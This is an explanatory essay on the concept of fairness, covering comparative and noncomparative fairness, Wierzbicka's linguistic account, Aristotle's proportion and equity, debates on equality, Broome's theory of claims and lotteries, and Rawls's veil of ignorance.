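# What Fairness Means in Everyday Life, Philosophy, Psychology and Sociology, and How Formal Algorithmic Definitions Differ

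## What people mean by "fair"

Fairness is a standard for judging how people treat one another, such as when they divide things up, run a contest or a trial, set a price, or talk about someone who is absent. Philosophers discuss it as part of justice or as something closely related to it. Psychologists and sociologists study when people think they have been treated fairly, and what they do when they think they have not. Computer scientists now write mathematical tests for it. They all took the word from everyday English, where it already had two meanings.

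The Cambridge Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines fairness as treating people "equally or in a way that is right or reasonable". *Fairness in classroom assessment*, a questionnaire study, quotes this definition at its start, and the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's *fairness* entry is nearly the same. The "or" matters because equal treatment requires at least two people, while a person can be treated rightly or reasonably without anyone else being involved in the comparison.

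Some everyday uses of "fair" compare people with each other, and others don't. An unfair advantage is always an advantage over somebody, and a fair share of a cake depends on how many people want some. But a garage that overcharges every customer by the same amount treats them equally, and its prices are still unfair. Similarly, a fair comment on a novel is one that the novel supports, whatever the reviewer wrote about other novels. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka (2006), in *English*, gives perhaps the clearest example, an only child who describes her father as "strict but fair". The remark makes sense even though she has no siblings whose treatment she could compare with her own.

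Lexicographers who list the two ideas as separate senses of the adjective have trouble keeping them apart. The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary's *fair* entry puts "free and fair elections" under treating everyone equally and according to the rules, while Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of fair* puts "fair elections" under what people think right or acceptable. Both placements make sense, since an election can be unfair because some votes count for less than others or because the count was dishonest. The distinction is also unclear in "fair share", which both dictionaries define as a reasonable amount. That is why someone can have more than their fair share of problems even though nobody divided the problems up.

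### Comparative and non-comparative fairness

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1974 paper *Noncomparative Justice* gave the two ideas their usual names, comparative and noncomparative justice. Feinberg argued that we sometimes cannot tell what a person is due without looking at others, as when we divide a limited stock of goods or apply a general rule to everyone who falls under it. In other cases, a person's own rights or deserts settle what she is due, and nothing we later learn about anyone else can logically change that judgement. Doing noncomparative justice to a group means judging each person against a standard rather than against the others. Equal treatment may well result, but it is not part of the idea.

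Feinberg distinguished comparative from non-comparative justice, and the same distinction applies to fairness. Comparative fairness depends on how someone treats one person relative to others, while non-comparative fairness depends on whether a person gets the treatment they should get, whatever happens to others.

A teacher who gives a C to an essay that merits an A has been unfair to its writer. If she marked the whole class down by two grades, the writer can't accuse her of favouritism, but the complaint that the essay merited an A is as strong as before. *Distributive Justice* distinguishes comparative fairness, which requires only that everyone get the same fraction of what is due to them, from full fairness, which requires that people get what is due to them. A bankrupt firm that pays each worker a tenth of the wages it owes meets the comparative standard but not the full one. A firm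 that pays one worker exactly what it owes her, and pays a colleague double for the same work, meets the full standard but not the comparative one.

The two can be hard to separate in an actual complaint. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, a paper about lotteries and cut-off scores, gives the example of Sandra, a mother of two children of the same age. If she lets one stay out all night and gives the other a strict curfew, the treatment is unequal and unfair. If she makes both stay in while all their friends go out, she has treated them equally, but they may still protest that it is unfair. The second protest also mentions other people, but the friends serve as evidence of what a teenager may reasonably expect. The children would have much the same grievance if every parent in town were as strict.

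The distinction also doesn't divide neatly by topic. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that what people deserve depends only on facts about them, whereas a just share of resources also depends on facts about others. Thomas Hurka replies in *desert holistic and individualistic* (2014) that desert has a comparative side too. His reply is plausible when two equally guilty accomplices get different sentences. Both sentences may fall within the range that the crime merits, but the accomplice with the longer one still has a complaint.

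### A protest about a broken rule

Wierzbicka's analysis offers an explanation for why one word covers two such different halves. She starts from the negative, "that's not fair", which appears to be more common in everyday talk than "that's fair". She defines it using only very simple words that she believes every language has, which keeps synonyms such as "equitable" out of the definition.

Her paraphrase is roughly that when people want to do things with other people, they know they can do some kinds of things but not other kinds, which would be bad for the people they are dealing with. Everyone counts on nobody doing those things, but this person has done one. Anybody who heard about it would agree, so others can tell the offender, "you can't do things like this". Calling something unfair is therefore a protest, on one's own behalf or someone else's, that a person broke a rule for dealing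 with others that everyone can recognise.

The word "fair" doesn't specify which rule applies. A parent who gives one child more sweets than the rest breaks a rule of equal treatment. In a story that Wierzbicka quotes, a man wrenches a magazine away from a boy, who howls that it isn't fair because he found it. The boy is appealing to finders keepers, not equal shares. A strict father's rule might be no television before homework. That rule binds him too, so if he still said no once his daughter had done her homework, he would be unfair as well as strict. Truth alone doesn't make a comment fair. A referee for a colleague's promotion may fairly write that the colleague is lazy, because a referee's job is to report what is relevant. Announcing it at the colleague's birthday party could be just as accurate but much less fair.

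On this account, equality is one of many rules that people appeal to when they say "fair". It may be the first that comes to mind, but Wierzbicka thinks that defining fairness as equality is like defining "good" as happiness or love, because both definitions substitute a favourite example for the word's meaning. The examples support her, since some of them, such as the boy's magazine, can't be described as cases of unequal distribution.

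The account is weaker where it assumes that people have agreed to common rules. Wierzbicka holds that it would be ridiculous to call prices unfair in a Moroccan market where vendors quote each buyer a different price, because buyers and sellers there have not agreed to a common rule about prices. But a tourist who has paid triple may still call them unfair. Wierzbicka could answer that the tourist wrongly assumes a rule from home applies, and that seems to explain the disagreement between tourist and vendor. It also means that many disputes about fairness are about which rules apply, and the meaning of "fair" can't settle those.

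### Whether other languages have the word

Wierzbicka also makes a much bolder claim, that "fair" has no equivalent in any other language and that the concept itself is an invention of modern English-speaking culture. She traces it to the political thought of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, especially John Locke's, and dates the familiar sense of "unfair" to the nineteenth. As evidence, she points out that speakers of other languages borrow the word. Germans say *das ist nicht fair*, and her own daughters, growing up in Australia, used to tell her *to nie fair* in otherwise Polish sentences.

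In January 2009 the economist Bart Wilson used Wierzbicka's claim to question what economists learn about fairness from the ultimatum game, an experiment in splitting a sum of money. The linguist Mark Liberman responded in Language Log's *No word for fair?*, partly by addressing her dates. Wierzbicka traces "fair play" to the end of the sixteenth century, but Liberman found it about a hundred years earlier, already used figuratively. In a fable by the Scottish poet Robert Henryson, who died in 1506, a wolf asks the sheep that has terrified him whether the sheep calls that fair play. John Skelton and an anonymous Robin Hood ballad also use the phrase.

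These lines leave part of Wierzbicka's history intact. She allows that "fair play" is old, and suggests that "fair" on its own later took on the idea of rules from the word "play". An English example from about 1300 that the Oxford English Dictionary files under "justly" could mean "well", as she says of many early uses, and Liberman accepts her dating of "unfair". But a poet who could joke about a sheep's unsporting behaviour around 1500 plainly had the idea that some conduct breaks the rules of dealing with others, two centuries before Locke could have spread it.

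Liberman's other, more fundamental objection is that a missing word is poor evidence of a missing concept. The journalist James Surowiecki had already made this point against Wilson, arguing that English speakers knew the feeling of *Schadenfreude* before they borrowed the word. Liberman added that words in every language have several senses. English "fair" also means "middling", but this doesn't show that English speakers confuse fairness with mediocrity. He had also seen no evidence that the language people speak affects how they play the ultimatum game.

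The most awkward counterexample for Wierzbicka came from a Slovenian speaker on Language Log, who reported that *pošten* matches "fair" closely and *pravičen* matches "just", so Slovenian has the pair of words that she thinks is peculiar to English. Slovenian children still shout *to ni fer*, apparently because the English loanword is shorter and sounds less stilted. One speaker's report is weak evidence, but if it is right, borrowing "fair" doesn't show that a language lacked the idea, and much of the argument based on German and Polish fails.

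One of Wierzbicka's own examples also raises a difficulty. Ann, an Aboriginal Australian woman with a sick child, asks her friend Janet, the storekeeper's wife, to open the shop on a Saturday afternoon. Janet refuses, because then everybody would want the same, and gives Ann some of her own bread instead. Ann counts Janet as a sister and feels that she has not been a good one. Wierzbicka concludes that Ann's culture has no concept of fairness, but the two women may share the concept and disagree about the rule. Ann's grievance fits the paraphrase of "not fair" rather well, because Janet has done something bad for her by breaking what Ann sees as a rule everyone knows, that sisters help each other.

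The claim is partly right. English has a common, colloquial word that speakers can contrast with "just", while the contrast is hard to express in several neighbouring languages. The philosopher John Rawls called his theory "justice as fairness". The German translation, *Gerechtigkeit als Fairness*, keeps the English word. The ordinary Swedish word *rättvisa* covers both ideas, so a Swedish translator used something closer to "justice as reasonableness". Translation into English can mislead too. When the psychologist Jean Piaget asked French-speaking children what was not *juste*, they mentioned unequal pieces of cake, but also lying, stealing and breaking things. The English version of his book uses "not fair" for all of these, which makes a study of right and wrong look like a study of fairness. Anyone who compares what people in different countries call fair has to account for these translation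 problems.

### "Fair" and "just"

English speakers often use "just" and "fair" interchangeably, as *FanFAIR*, a paper on checking data sets for bias, notes. The paper ties justice to giving people their due and fairness to judging without interest or bias. But in some contexts only one of the words fits. Wierzbicka observes that a king in an old story can be just but hardly fair, while a teacher today is fair but hardly just. Laws are just or unjust, while rules are fair or unfair. In her account, justice comes from somebody with power over others, whereas fairness holds among people doing something together under rules that bind them all, even when they are not equals, like teacher and pupil.

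In *Fairness as Order*, the philosopher Cupit (2011) compares how we use the words "fair" and "just". We readily call one arrangement "fairer" than another, but we are more likely to say "less unjust" than "juster". We also speak of "injustices" but hardly ever of "unfairnesses". This pattern suggests that an act is either unjust or not, and that each injustice is a separate wrong, while fairness is a quality that a whole arrangement has to a greater or lesser degree. Merriam-Webster's *Fair* entry draws a similar contrast, associating "fair" with a balance of conflicting interests and "just" with the exact following of a standard.

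The history of the word fits the idea that gives Cupit's paper its title, that fairness is a kind of order. "Fair" comes from Old English *fæger*, "pleasing" or "attractive", and described faces and weather before it described conduct. Etymology proves little by itself ("nice" once meant "foolish"). The grammatical evidence also has exceptions. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) uses the comparative to ask whether we need to know what is just at all or only which of the available options is juster, so philosophers can treat justice as a matter of degree. Cupit's evidence is still good evidence of what speakers find natural.

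Examples show the difference between fairness and justice more plainly than grammar does. A coin toss is a fair way to decide which team starts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry points out that neither team has a claim of justice to go first. If Bill steals Alice's computer, justice demands that he give it back, even if Alice was richer than she deserved to be, and "unfair" would be an oddly mild word for the theft. The entry's core definition of justice, which comes from Roman law, is the constant will to give each person his or her due. This is close to non-comparative fairness, which is one reason philosophers so often treat justice and fairness together.

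In machine learning, where computer programs learn from data to make predictions, "fair" has a third, technical use. It refers to an exact statistical property of a system's predictions or decisions. *Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design* counts more than 20 such definitions in computer science. Under one popular definition, according to *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023), "equal treatment" means equal outcomes for different groups. This is different from what a child means when complaining about getting too few sweets, or a customer about too large a bill.

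## Fairness as equal treatment

Equal treatment does not always mean equal shares. Aristotle observed in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people quarrel when equals get unequal shares and when unequals get equal ones. According to *Book 5*, a just distribution involves at least two people and two shares, and the shares should be in the same ratio as the people. If one partner put 300 coins into a venture and another put in 100, the first should get three times as much of the profit. The shares should be equal only when the ratio is one to one.

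The ratio depends on what we measure about the people. Aristotle thought everyone agreed that shares should follow merit but disagreed about what counts as merit. Democrats counted free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence. When shares are proportional to what each person contributed, psychologists call this the equity rule.

Whether people are treated equally can depend on what is measured, as a parable in the Gospel of Matthew shows. A landowner hires labourers at dawn for a denarius, the usual wage for a day, and goes on hiring until an hour before evening. He then pays everyone a denarius. The men who have worked since dawn grumble that he has made the latecomers equal to them, although they themselves bore the heat of the day. Everyone's daily pay is equal, but the last men hired earned about twelve times as much per hour as the first. Paying the last men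 a twelfth of a denarius would equalise their hourly rate with that of the first but make the daily pay unequal, and only a wage of zero would be equal on both measures. The landowner replies that he paid the early workers what they had agreed to and may be generous with his own money, a defence that doesn't mention equality.

*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991) gives modern cases with the same structure. A police force that sets one minimum height for recruits applies the same standard to everyone but turns away a larger share of women than men. A proposal to give graduates two votes still gives every citizen a vote and applies the same educational test to everyone. Critics call both arrangements unequal, but defenders can truthfully call them equal.

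### Whether "treat like cases alike" is empty

Both sides of many disputes can claim equality, so perhaps it settles none of them. The law professor Peter Westen argued this in a 1982 article, *The Empty Idea of Equality*. Burton, in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, lays out the argument before attacking it. The rule "treat like cases alike" must concern people who are alike in a morally relevant respect. If it covered only people alike in every respect, it would apply to nobody, and if it covered people alike in any respect, it would require the same treatment for everybody. But to know which respects are morally relevant, we already need a standard for how to treat people. Once we have that standard, we can apply it to each person separately, and the rule adds nothing.

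If votes should carry weight in proportion to the voter's rationality, then citizens' votes should count equally if the citizens are equally rational and unequally if they aren't. The equality or inequality follows from the standard, which mentions neither. Individual fairness, the machine-learning criterion that similar people should receive similar predictions, likewise depends on a measure of similarity that must come from elsewhere. Westen also thought that talk of equality caused confusion and that lawyers and moralists should give it up.

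He is most convincing about complaints that sound comparative but aren't. Suppose the police break up black citizens' demonstrations but not white citizens'. The black demonstrators may well protest that this is unequal, but Waldron points out that they would not be satisfied if the police began breaking up everyone's demonstrations. They want to exercise a right they have regardless of how anyone else is treated. Westen borrows another example from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, which makes their treatment equal but no better for the subjects.

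Burton replied that rules are just as empty as equality. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words don't settle whether it protects someone who hangs the state governor in effigy, or someone who hangs the actual governor. Both acts can express a political opinion and both harm the governor's interests, so judges have to decide which feature matters. They ask whether the act is more like a speech criticising the governor or more like hanging one's spouse, which is an attempt to treat like cases alike. Anyone who discards equality for being empty should therefore discard rules as well, which would make legal argument impossible. This is a good reason to keep talking about equality, but it doesn't show that the principle has the content Westen found missing, because a judge who compares effigies with speeches still needs a view of which similarities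 matter.

Waldron goes further and argues that equality can help us choose the standard. During the Iraqi missile attacks on Israel in 1991, the Israeli government issued gas masks to its citizens but not to people living in the occupied territories, and said it didn't have enough for everyone. With too few masks, the only way to give everyone the same number was to give out none. The government could have put citizens first, or rescue workers, or the people most exposed. A rescue worker with a mask can help those who have none, so even people who go without have a reason to accept that rule. The rule favouring the most exposed also has an egalitarian defence. If people with a sealed room face a 10% risk of harm and people without one face a 50% risk, giving masks to the second group brings the risks closer together. Putting citizens first offers non-citizens nothing, and Waldron concludes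 that equal concern for everyone under the government's power excludes that rule but doesn't decide between the other two.

Westen, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, replies that a right to equal concern is simply a right to concern that everybody has, so the word "equal" is redundant here too. Waldron concedes that this may be true, but he thinks the word is useful because of what it denies. In 1907 the English philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and black people would have to be sacrificed so that far fewer white men could live a higher life. A principle that rules this out isn't empty, whether or not it contains the word "equal". Westen's argument works against the bare formula that like cases should be treated alike, but much less well against the idea that everyone's interests count.

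There may also be a principle of equality that is purely comparative without being a tautology. Peters agrees with Westen about the traditional formula, but identifies a different principle, under which the treatment one person has received is itself a reason to treat another the same way. This principle can conflict with the governing standard. If a teacher mistakenly gives one pupil an extra day for an essay, the deadline doesn't entitle the others to one, but under Peters's principle the teacher has a reason to give them one too.

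### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished "equal treatment" from "treatment as an equal". Equal treatment gives people the same share of something, or the same chance of it, while treatment as an equal gives them the same concern. In his example, as Waldron reports it, a parent has one dose of medicine left for two children with the same disease. One child is dying and the other is merely uncomfortable. If the parent tosses a coin, the children get equal treatment, because each has the same chance of the medicine. But the parent hasn't treated them as equals, because he or she has ignored how much more the dying child stands to lose.

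Westen didn't think this distinguished two kinds of equality. On his view, a parent should apply whichever rule they believe in, tossing a coin or going by need, equally to both children, and Dworkin simply prefers the second rule. Waldron calls the point "correct but superficial", because it leaves open whether equal concern is the reason to prefer going by need. It very probably is, since a parent who tossed a coin, even a fair one, would seem not to care enough about the dying child.

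The less sick child in the example also has some reason to want the medicine and presumably some claim to it, but that claim seems to count for nothing when the parent decides by need. According to the most influential philosophical theory of fair division, weaker claims do count.

### Broome's theory

The theory comes from John Broome, a British philosopher who also worked as an economist. He published its main statement, *Fairness*, in 1990. *Allocative fairness* (2025), a survey article, describes the theory as the starting point for the recent literature on fair allocation. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller reconstructs the theory and argues that most of its critics have misread it.

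Broome starts from the reasons why a person should get some good. He calls a reason a claim if it is a duty owed to that person. A hospital might have reason to treat a surgeon before other patients because she could then operate on many more, but this isn't a claim, since the hospital doesn't owe it to her. Claims can come from needs, from rights such as property rights, from debts of gratitude or from a mixture of these. Need alone doesn't always create a claim. Piller points out that someone who needs an onion for his dinner may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped in the past, but not on most other people who own onions.

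With ordinary reasons, we weigh them up and act on the heavier side. Broome thinks that handling claims only in this way would ignore the fact that they belong to separate people. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. Equal claims get equal satisfaction and stronger claims get more, but weaker claims must get something too. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, puts the rule for divisible goods as a formula:

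share = (strength of the person's claim ÷ total strength of all claims) × amount of the good

Suppose three people have claims of strength 2, 1 and 1 on 120 sacks of grain. The total strength is 4, so the first person gets 2/4 of the grain (60 sacks) and the others get 1/4 each (30 sacks). Claims of 10, 5 and 5 would give the same shares, because only the ratios matter.

A claim can also have an amount, which is easy to confuse with its strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, imagine that Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Both claims are debts and equally strong, so Romeo should satisfy them equally by repaying half of each, 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. Giving each man 20 would satisfy all of Abram's claim but only a third of Benvolio's.

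A good that can't be divided, such as a donor heart, can't be shared in proportion to people's claims. Broome suggests a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. Sharadin calculates these chances with the same formula as the shares, setting the amount of the good to one, so our three claimants would have chances of 50%, 25% and 25%.

### Why a lottery is only second best

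Broome's main argument for the theory is that it explains the value of lotteries. In standard utility theory, if two outcomes are equally good, any gamble between them is exactly as good as either one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this is wrong when the outcomes involve different people. If two people have equal claims to one good, tossing a coin seems better than simply giving it to one of them. On Broome's theory, this is because the toss gives equal claims an equal chance. But one person still ends up with the good and the other with nothing, so their claims are not treated equally in every way. A lottery is therefore fairer than picking someone outright, but not perfectly fair.

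A simpler explanation is that a lottery does divide the good. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager argued that a 50% chance is an equal share of an indivisible good, just as half a pie is an equal share of a pie. Piller answers that when two people divide a pie nothing is left over, but when they split the chances one of them still gets the whole good. He thinks several critics wrongly attribute this explanation to Broome because they were misled by his remark that a chance gives a person "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". On Piller's reading, the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, and Broome needn't hold that a chance of a heart is a substitute for a heart. Sharadin also defends Broome but reads the phrase differently, describing the chance as a surrogate for satisfying the claim.

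In these cases, giving the good to nobody would be perfectly fair, because equal claims would then be equally unsatisfied. The same is true of divisible goods. The shares of 60, 30 and 30 assumed that all the grain was handed out, but for Broome 40, 20 and 20 would be just as fair, and so would 0, 0 and 0, because the proportions are the same. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making people equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. They usually treat it as a problem for a theory of equality.

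Broome accepts it because he thinks all fairness is comparative. In his view, claims require us to satisfy them and to satisfy them proportionally, but only the second requirement belongs to fairness. He still objects to throwing away the grain, because doing so would violate the first requirement and waste the good that the grain could do.

It follows that people sometimes ought to act unfairly. Piller describes a doctor who can treat either one patient or two others, all with equal claims. Treating nobody would be perfectly fair, but the doctor should clearly treat someone. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, gives the case of saving either five people or one. Broome thinks the fairest way to save anyone is to toss a coin, since this gives all six people the same chance. He can still hold that saving four more lives outweighs the unfairness of giving the one person no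 chance.

Outside philosophy, people sometimes prefer that nobody get the good. In Piller's example, two children want different Sunday outings and refuse to draw lots, because each would rather stay at home than watch the other win. On Broome's theory, staying at home would be fairer, though most parents would call the children's preference spite. That fairness may still not be a reason to cancel the outing.

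### Whether fairness also requires giving people their due

The philosopher Brad Hooker finds this view too narrow. If I owe money to two people and burn it instead of paying them, I have treated them identically, but Hooker thinks I have treated neither fairly. Piller offers an example that counts against the view he himself defends, in which a lecturer marks essays by throwing dice. Every student goes through the same procedure, so the marking is completely fair on Broome's account.

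Piller replies that the students have a serious complaint, but we can call it a complaint of injustice. He recalls a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser supposedly said that the beating was unjust but not unfair, because everyone got beaten. The joke works because listeners recognise a purely comparative idea of fairness. If the lecturer read one poor essay properly and gave it the low mark it deserved, its writer could complain that he alone had been denied a throw of the dice, and we need a word for that complaint too. Piller allows that ordinary speakers might equally well call the dice-marking itself unfair.

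This last concession seems right, and it means that much of the dispute is about the word "unfair", which English speakers use for both complaints. Broome's theory covers one of them, while Wintein and Heilmann try to cover both. On their account, fairness has two requirements. The first is to satisfy people's independent claims as far as possible without giving anyone more than their claim, and the second is to satisfy claims in proportion. The first takes priority when they conflict. Romeo must therefore pay out all of his 40, because paying only 5 and 15 would be proportional but would give his creditors less than he could.

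Hooker also doubts that the theory has a subject matter of its own. He reads Broome as dividing moral reasons into three groups: benefits and harms, strict prohibitions such as the one on killing, and a remaining group that includes need, desert and agreement. Fairness would govern the third group. But satisfying a need is usually a benefit too, so the borders between groups look arbitrary. Piller answers that Broome doesn't need these borders. A claim gives us a reason to satisfy it, which we can weigh against other reasons, but fairness also requires us to treat it proportionally alongside other people's claims. For Piller, this requirement makes fairness distinctive, whatever the source of the claims.

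### Whether weak claims deserve a chance

Hooker's best-known objection uses the shortage of medicine again. You need a dose to save your life, and I need the same dose to save my little finger. If a life is a thousand times more important, a lottery weighted by importance would give you 999 chances in 1,000 and me one. Hooker thinks, as Dworkin's parent presumably would, that it is completely fair to let you have the medicine and wrong to take any risk of my getting it instead.

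Piller defends Broome by pointing out that a weighted lottery can have a fair procedure but an unfair result, and that both count. Suppose two people have worked on a task and one of them can go home early. If their contributions give them claims in the ratio 51 to 49, sending the harder worker home without a lottery would reduce the other's chance from 49% to zero. A lottery might satisfy the weaker claim, but that claim is only slightly weaker, so the lottery looks fairer. If the ratio is 90 to 10, skipping the lottery takes away only a 10% chance, while holding it might reward someone who did a ninth as much work. Piller thinks it would be fairer in this case to send the harder worker home. Broome recommended a lottery when claims are "equal or roughly equal", which supports this reading.

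The defence makes the theory less definite, though. In the example with claims of 2, 1 and 1, choosing the strongest claimant outright would deprive each of the others of a 25% chance, while the lottery has a 50% chance of satisfying a claim half as strong. Proportionality determines the odds in a lottery but not whether to hold one. Piller accepts this and says that decision requires an ethical judgement from outside the theory.

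Lazenby would remove the need for that judgement. He agrees that giving people chances contributes something to fairness, but only as a tie-breaker, after we have made the outcome as fair as we can. The person with the 51% claim would then always get the good. Broome offers a counterexample in which two equally hungry people have equal chances of some food. If one becomes very slightly less hungry, it's hard to believe that his fair chance drops from 50% to zero. Broome adds that if the smallest difference in claims could cancel the case for a lottery, the fairness of lotteries would be a remarkably feeble value. Piller finds this a good argument but admits that opponents will say it begs the question, because they deny that a lottery between unequal claims has any fairness at all. Which side is right depends largely on what one thinks about near-ties, and the hunger case supports Broome's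 view.

A weighted lottery, which gives people unequal chances, also requires working out how large each person's chance should be. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood argue that we usually can't do this. If one person will die without the medicine and another will lose a finger, the second person's chance should be higher if they would lose an arm instead, but Kirkpatrick and Eastwood say there is no accurate way to calculate how much higher. They conclude that fairness can't require weighted lotteries, because it can't require the impossible.

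Sharadin replies that the objection would also rule out dividing grain in proportion to claims, which needs the same numbers and which hardly anyone rejects. Often we know the ratio between two claims without knowing how strong either is, as when two people will both die without the medicine. Even when we don't know the ratio, the principle may still be right. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, requires people to know exactly how confident they were beforehand. Almost nobody does, but we use rough approximations to the rule rather than conclude that it is wrong.

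Piller adds that Kirkpatrick and Eastwood assume that claims have exact strengths which we can't discover. If claims do have exact strengths, utility theory may be able to measure them. If they don't, there is no exact number to find, and a range is enough. When one person could lose an arm and another a finger, he suggests giving the stronger claim a chance of anywhere from about 75% to 98%. These replies preserve the theory as an account of what fairness is, but they are less useful to a doctor who has to set the odds, since the difference between 75% and 98% is very large for the person who might lose an arm.

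### Where claims come from

Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, raises the prior question of whether fairness is only about satisfying claims that people already have. If it is, fairness can't help decide who should have which claims, or guide us in sharing out things that we owe to nobody. Nobody could then have a claim to fair treatment itself, or be wronged by unfair treatment as such.

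Tomlin's example is a divorced father who takes one daughter to the zoo and leaves out her younger sister. He doesn't take the neighbour's daughter either, but only his own younger daughter has a grievance. On Broome's theory, the younger daughter must have a claim that the neighbour's daughter lacks. That claim may be to get what her sister gets, or simply to be treated fairly. Either way, Tomlin argues, equality or fairness helps create the claim, when the theory was supposed to start from claims and work out what is fair.

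A defender of Broome could say that both daughters, unlike the neighbour's daughter, already have a claim to their father's attention. The father has satisfied one claim more than the other, and no new claim is needed. Broome could also resist the last of Tomlin's conclusions, since in *Weighing Goods* (1991) he describes unfairness as a harm to the person whose claim gets less than proportional satisfaction. Wu (2022) finds several problems in Broome's theory but defends its central idea of proportionate satisfaction.

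But suppose the father already gives both girls all the attention he owes them, and the zoo trip is an extra treat. The younger one will still say it isn't fair, and most people would agree with her. A defender of Broome must then either find another claim the father hasn't satisfied or tell her she is mistaken. Both are difficult, and Tomlin's seems the hardest of these objections to answer within Broome's theory.

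## Fairness as right or reasonable treatment

A teacher finds a classroom window broken on Monday morning. A storm broke it, but she assumes that one of her pupils is to blame and keeps the whole class in for an hour. The pupils all get the same punishment, and none of them did anything. Most people would call this unfair, which gives us a short argument that fairness is more than equal treatment:

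1. The teacher treats her pupils equally.
2. She treats them unfairly.
3. If fairness were only equal treatment, nobody could treat people equally and still be unfair to them.
4. So fairness is more than equal treatment.

The conclusion follows, and the third premise just states what "only" means, so anyone who disagrees has to deny that the detention was equal or that it was unfair.

The pupils' complaint doesn't depend on comparing them with anyone else. We could use comparisons to deny that the detention was equal, since the pupils next door were just as innocent and went home on time, while pupils who really do break windows get the same hour. The teacher has therefore treated like cases differently and unlike cases alike. But if the head kept in the whole school, and nobody anywhere had ever broken a window, each pupil could still say "I didn't do it". In Feinberg's terms, the complaint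 is noncomparative.

Discriminatory rules are weaker examples of this point. Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, uses "formal fairness" to mean applying the same rules consistently and impartially to everyone. A business club could apply a rule against Jewish members impartially, and the rule would still be unfair. But it is unfair at least partly because it treats Jews differently from everyone else, so someone who thinks fairness is equality can also condemn it, though they can't condemn the detention on that ground.

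### Whether the detention was unfair or only unjust

The more serious reply is that the teacher's wrong was injustice or cruelty rather than unfairness. Piller said much the same about the lecturer who marks essays by throwing dice. Cruelty is the weaker suggestion, because an hour's detention isn't cruel and cutting it to five minutes wouldn't answer the pupils' objection.

"Unjust" fits the detention much better, since punishing the innocent is a standard example of injustice. But an act can be both unjust and unfair, and people make the same protest when "unjust" sounds too grand, as with a sarcastic review by someone who didn't finish the book. As with the dice, much of the disagreement is about the word "unfair", and the pupils' complaint is equally valid whichever word they use.

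The argument shows that equality isn't enough, but not how the teacher should have treated the pupils, beyond not punishing them for the weather. For that we need an account of right or reasonable treatment, and a less obvious case will help us test the possible accounts.

### A deadline missed in hospital

Suppose a university gives students five days to write an exam at home, from noon on Sunday to noon on Friday. Late scripts get zero. At noon on Wednesday one student goes into hospital with appendicitis. She comes out at noon on Saturday and hands in her script at noon on Monday. Another student finishes on Thursday, oversleeps on Friday and hands his in two hours late.

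If equal treatment means the same deadline for everyone, both students get zero. If it means the same time to work, the first student's script should count, because she too had five days outside hospital, but the oversleeper still gets zero, because he had his five days. As with the labourers in the vineyard, whether treatment is equal depends on what we measure.

Now suppose that the whole class gets food poisoning from the university canteen on Sunday morning and spends the week in hospital. The students all had the same deadline, and they were equally unable to work. Giving everyone a zero would be equal on both measures but obviously unfair, so even a better measure of equality wouldn't always give the right answer.

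### Aristotle's equity

Aristotle called the virtue that the university needs here *epieikeia*, usually translated as "equity". It is unrelated to the equity rule about rewards and contributions. In *Book 5* he asks how equity can differ from justice, as it seems to, if both are good. He answers that equity is a kind of justice, and better than the justice we get by following the law to the letter, because it corrects the law.

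Aristotle argues that the law needs correcting because it has to be general, and no general rule can get some matters right. A sensible lawmaker chooses a rule that works in most cases, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the law or the lawmaker. In an exceptional case, he says, we should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there, and as he would have written the law if he had known of the case. He compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone.

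Whoever set the exam deadline presumably wanted to stop students from giving themselves extra time, and wasn't thinking about students with appendicitis. If asked, they would very probably have made an exception for a student in hospital, but not for one who overslept. The canteen case is just as easy to judge. We don't have to compare the student with her classmates to reach these judgments, but we do have to know what the deadline was for.

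The account is less helpful when the rule has no gap. Suppose the examiners considered illness and decided on zero anyway. They may have had a good reason, such as publishing the answers at one minute past noon, in which case a new exam paper might be the best solution. Or they may have been harsh. Asking what the lawmaker would have said about illness doesn't help here, because the examiners have already decided. Aristotle could still call the rule unjust, since he recognises a justice higher than the law's, but his discussion of equity doesn't supply a test for it.

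On a common reading, Aristotle lets judges make this correction themselves, departing from a legal rule whenever it would produce injustice. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, argues that this reading fits badly with much else that Aristotle wrote. If rules never bind judges when the result is unjust, they are little more than reminders of what usually matters. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that an arbitrator goes by equity and a judge by the law, a contrast that would nearly disappear if judges could always appeal to equity too. In the *Politics*, he warns against changing laws lightly, even if that means leaving some errors in place.

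Beever's worry also applies to exams. A student who met the deadline despite a heavy cold could reasonably object if examiners waived it for anyone whose story they found moving. Equity requires judgement, but people who followed a rule also have an interest in how readily others are excused from it.

### Rawls and the veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) tries to say what makes the rules themselves fair. He asks us to imagine people choosing together, once and for all, the principles that will govern their society's main institutions. He calls this situation the original position. The people in it choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which means they don't know their class, talents or fortune, or even what they want from life. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and if he knew he was poor he would probably propose the opposite.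 Because he knows neither, he can't tailor the principles to suit himself.

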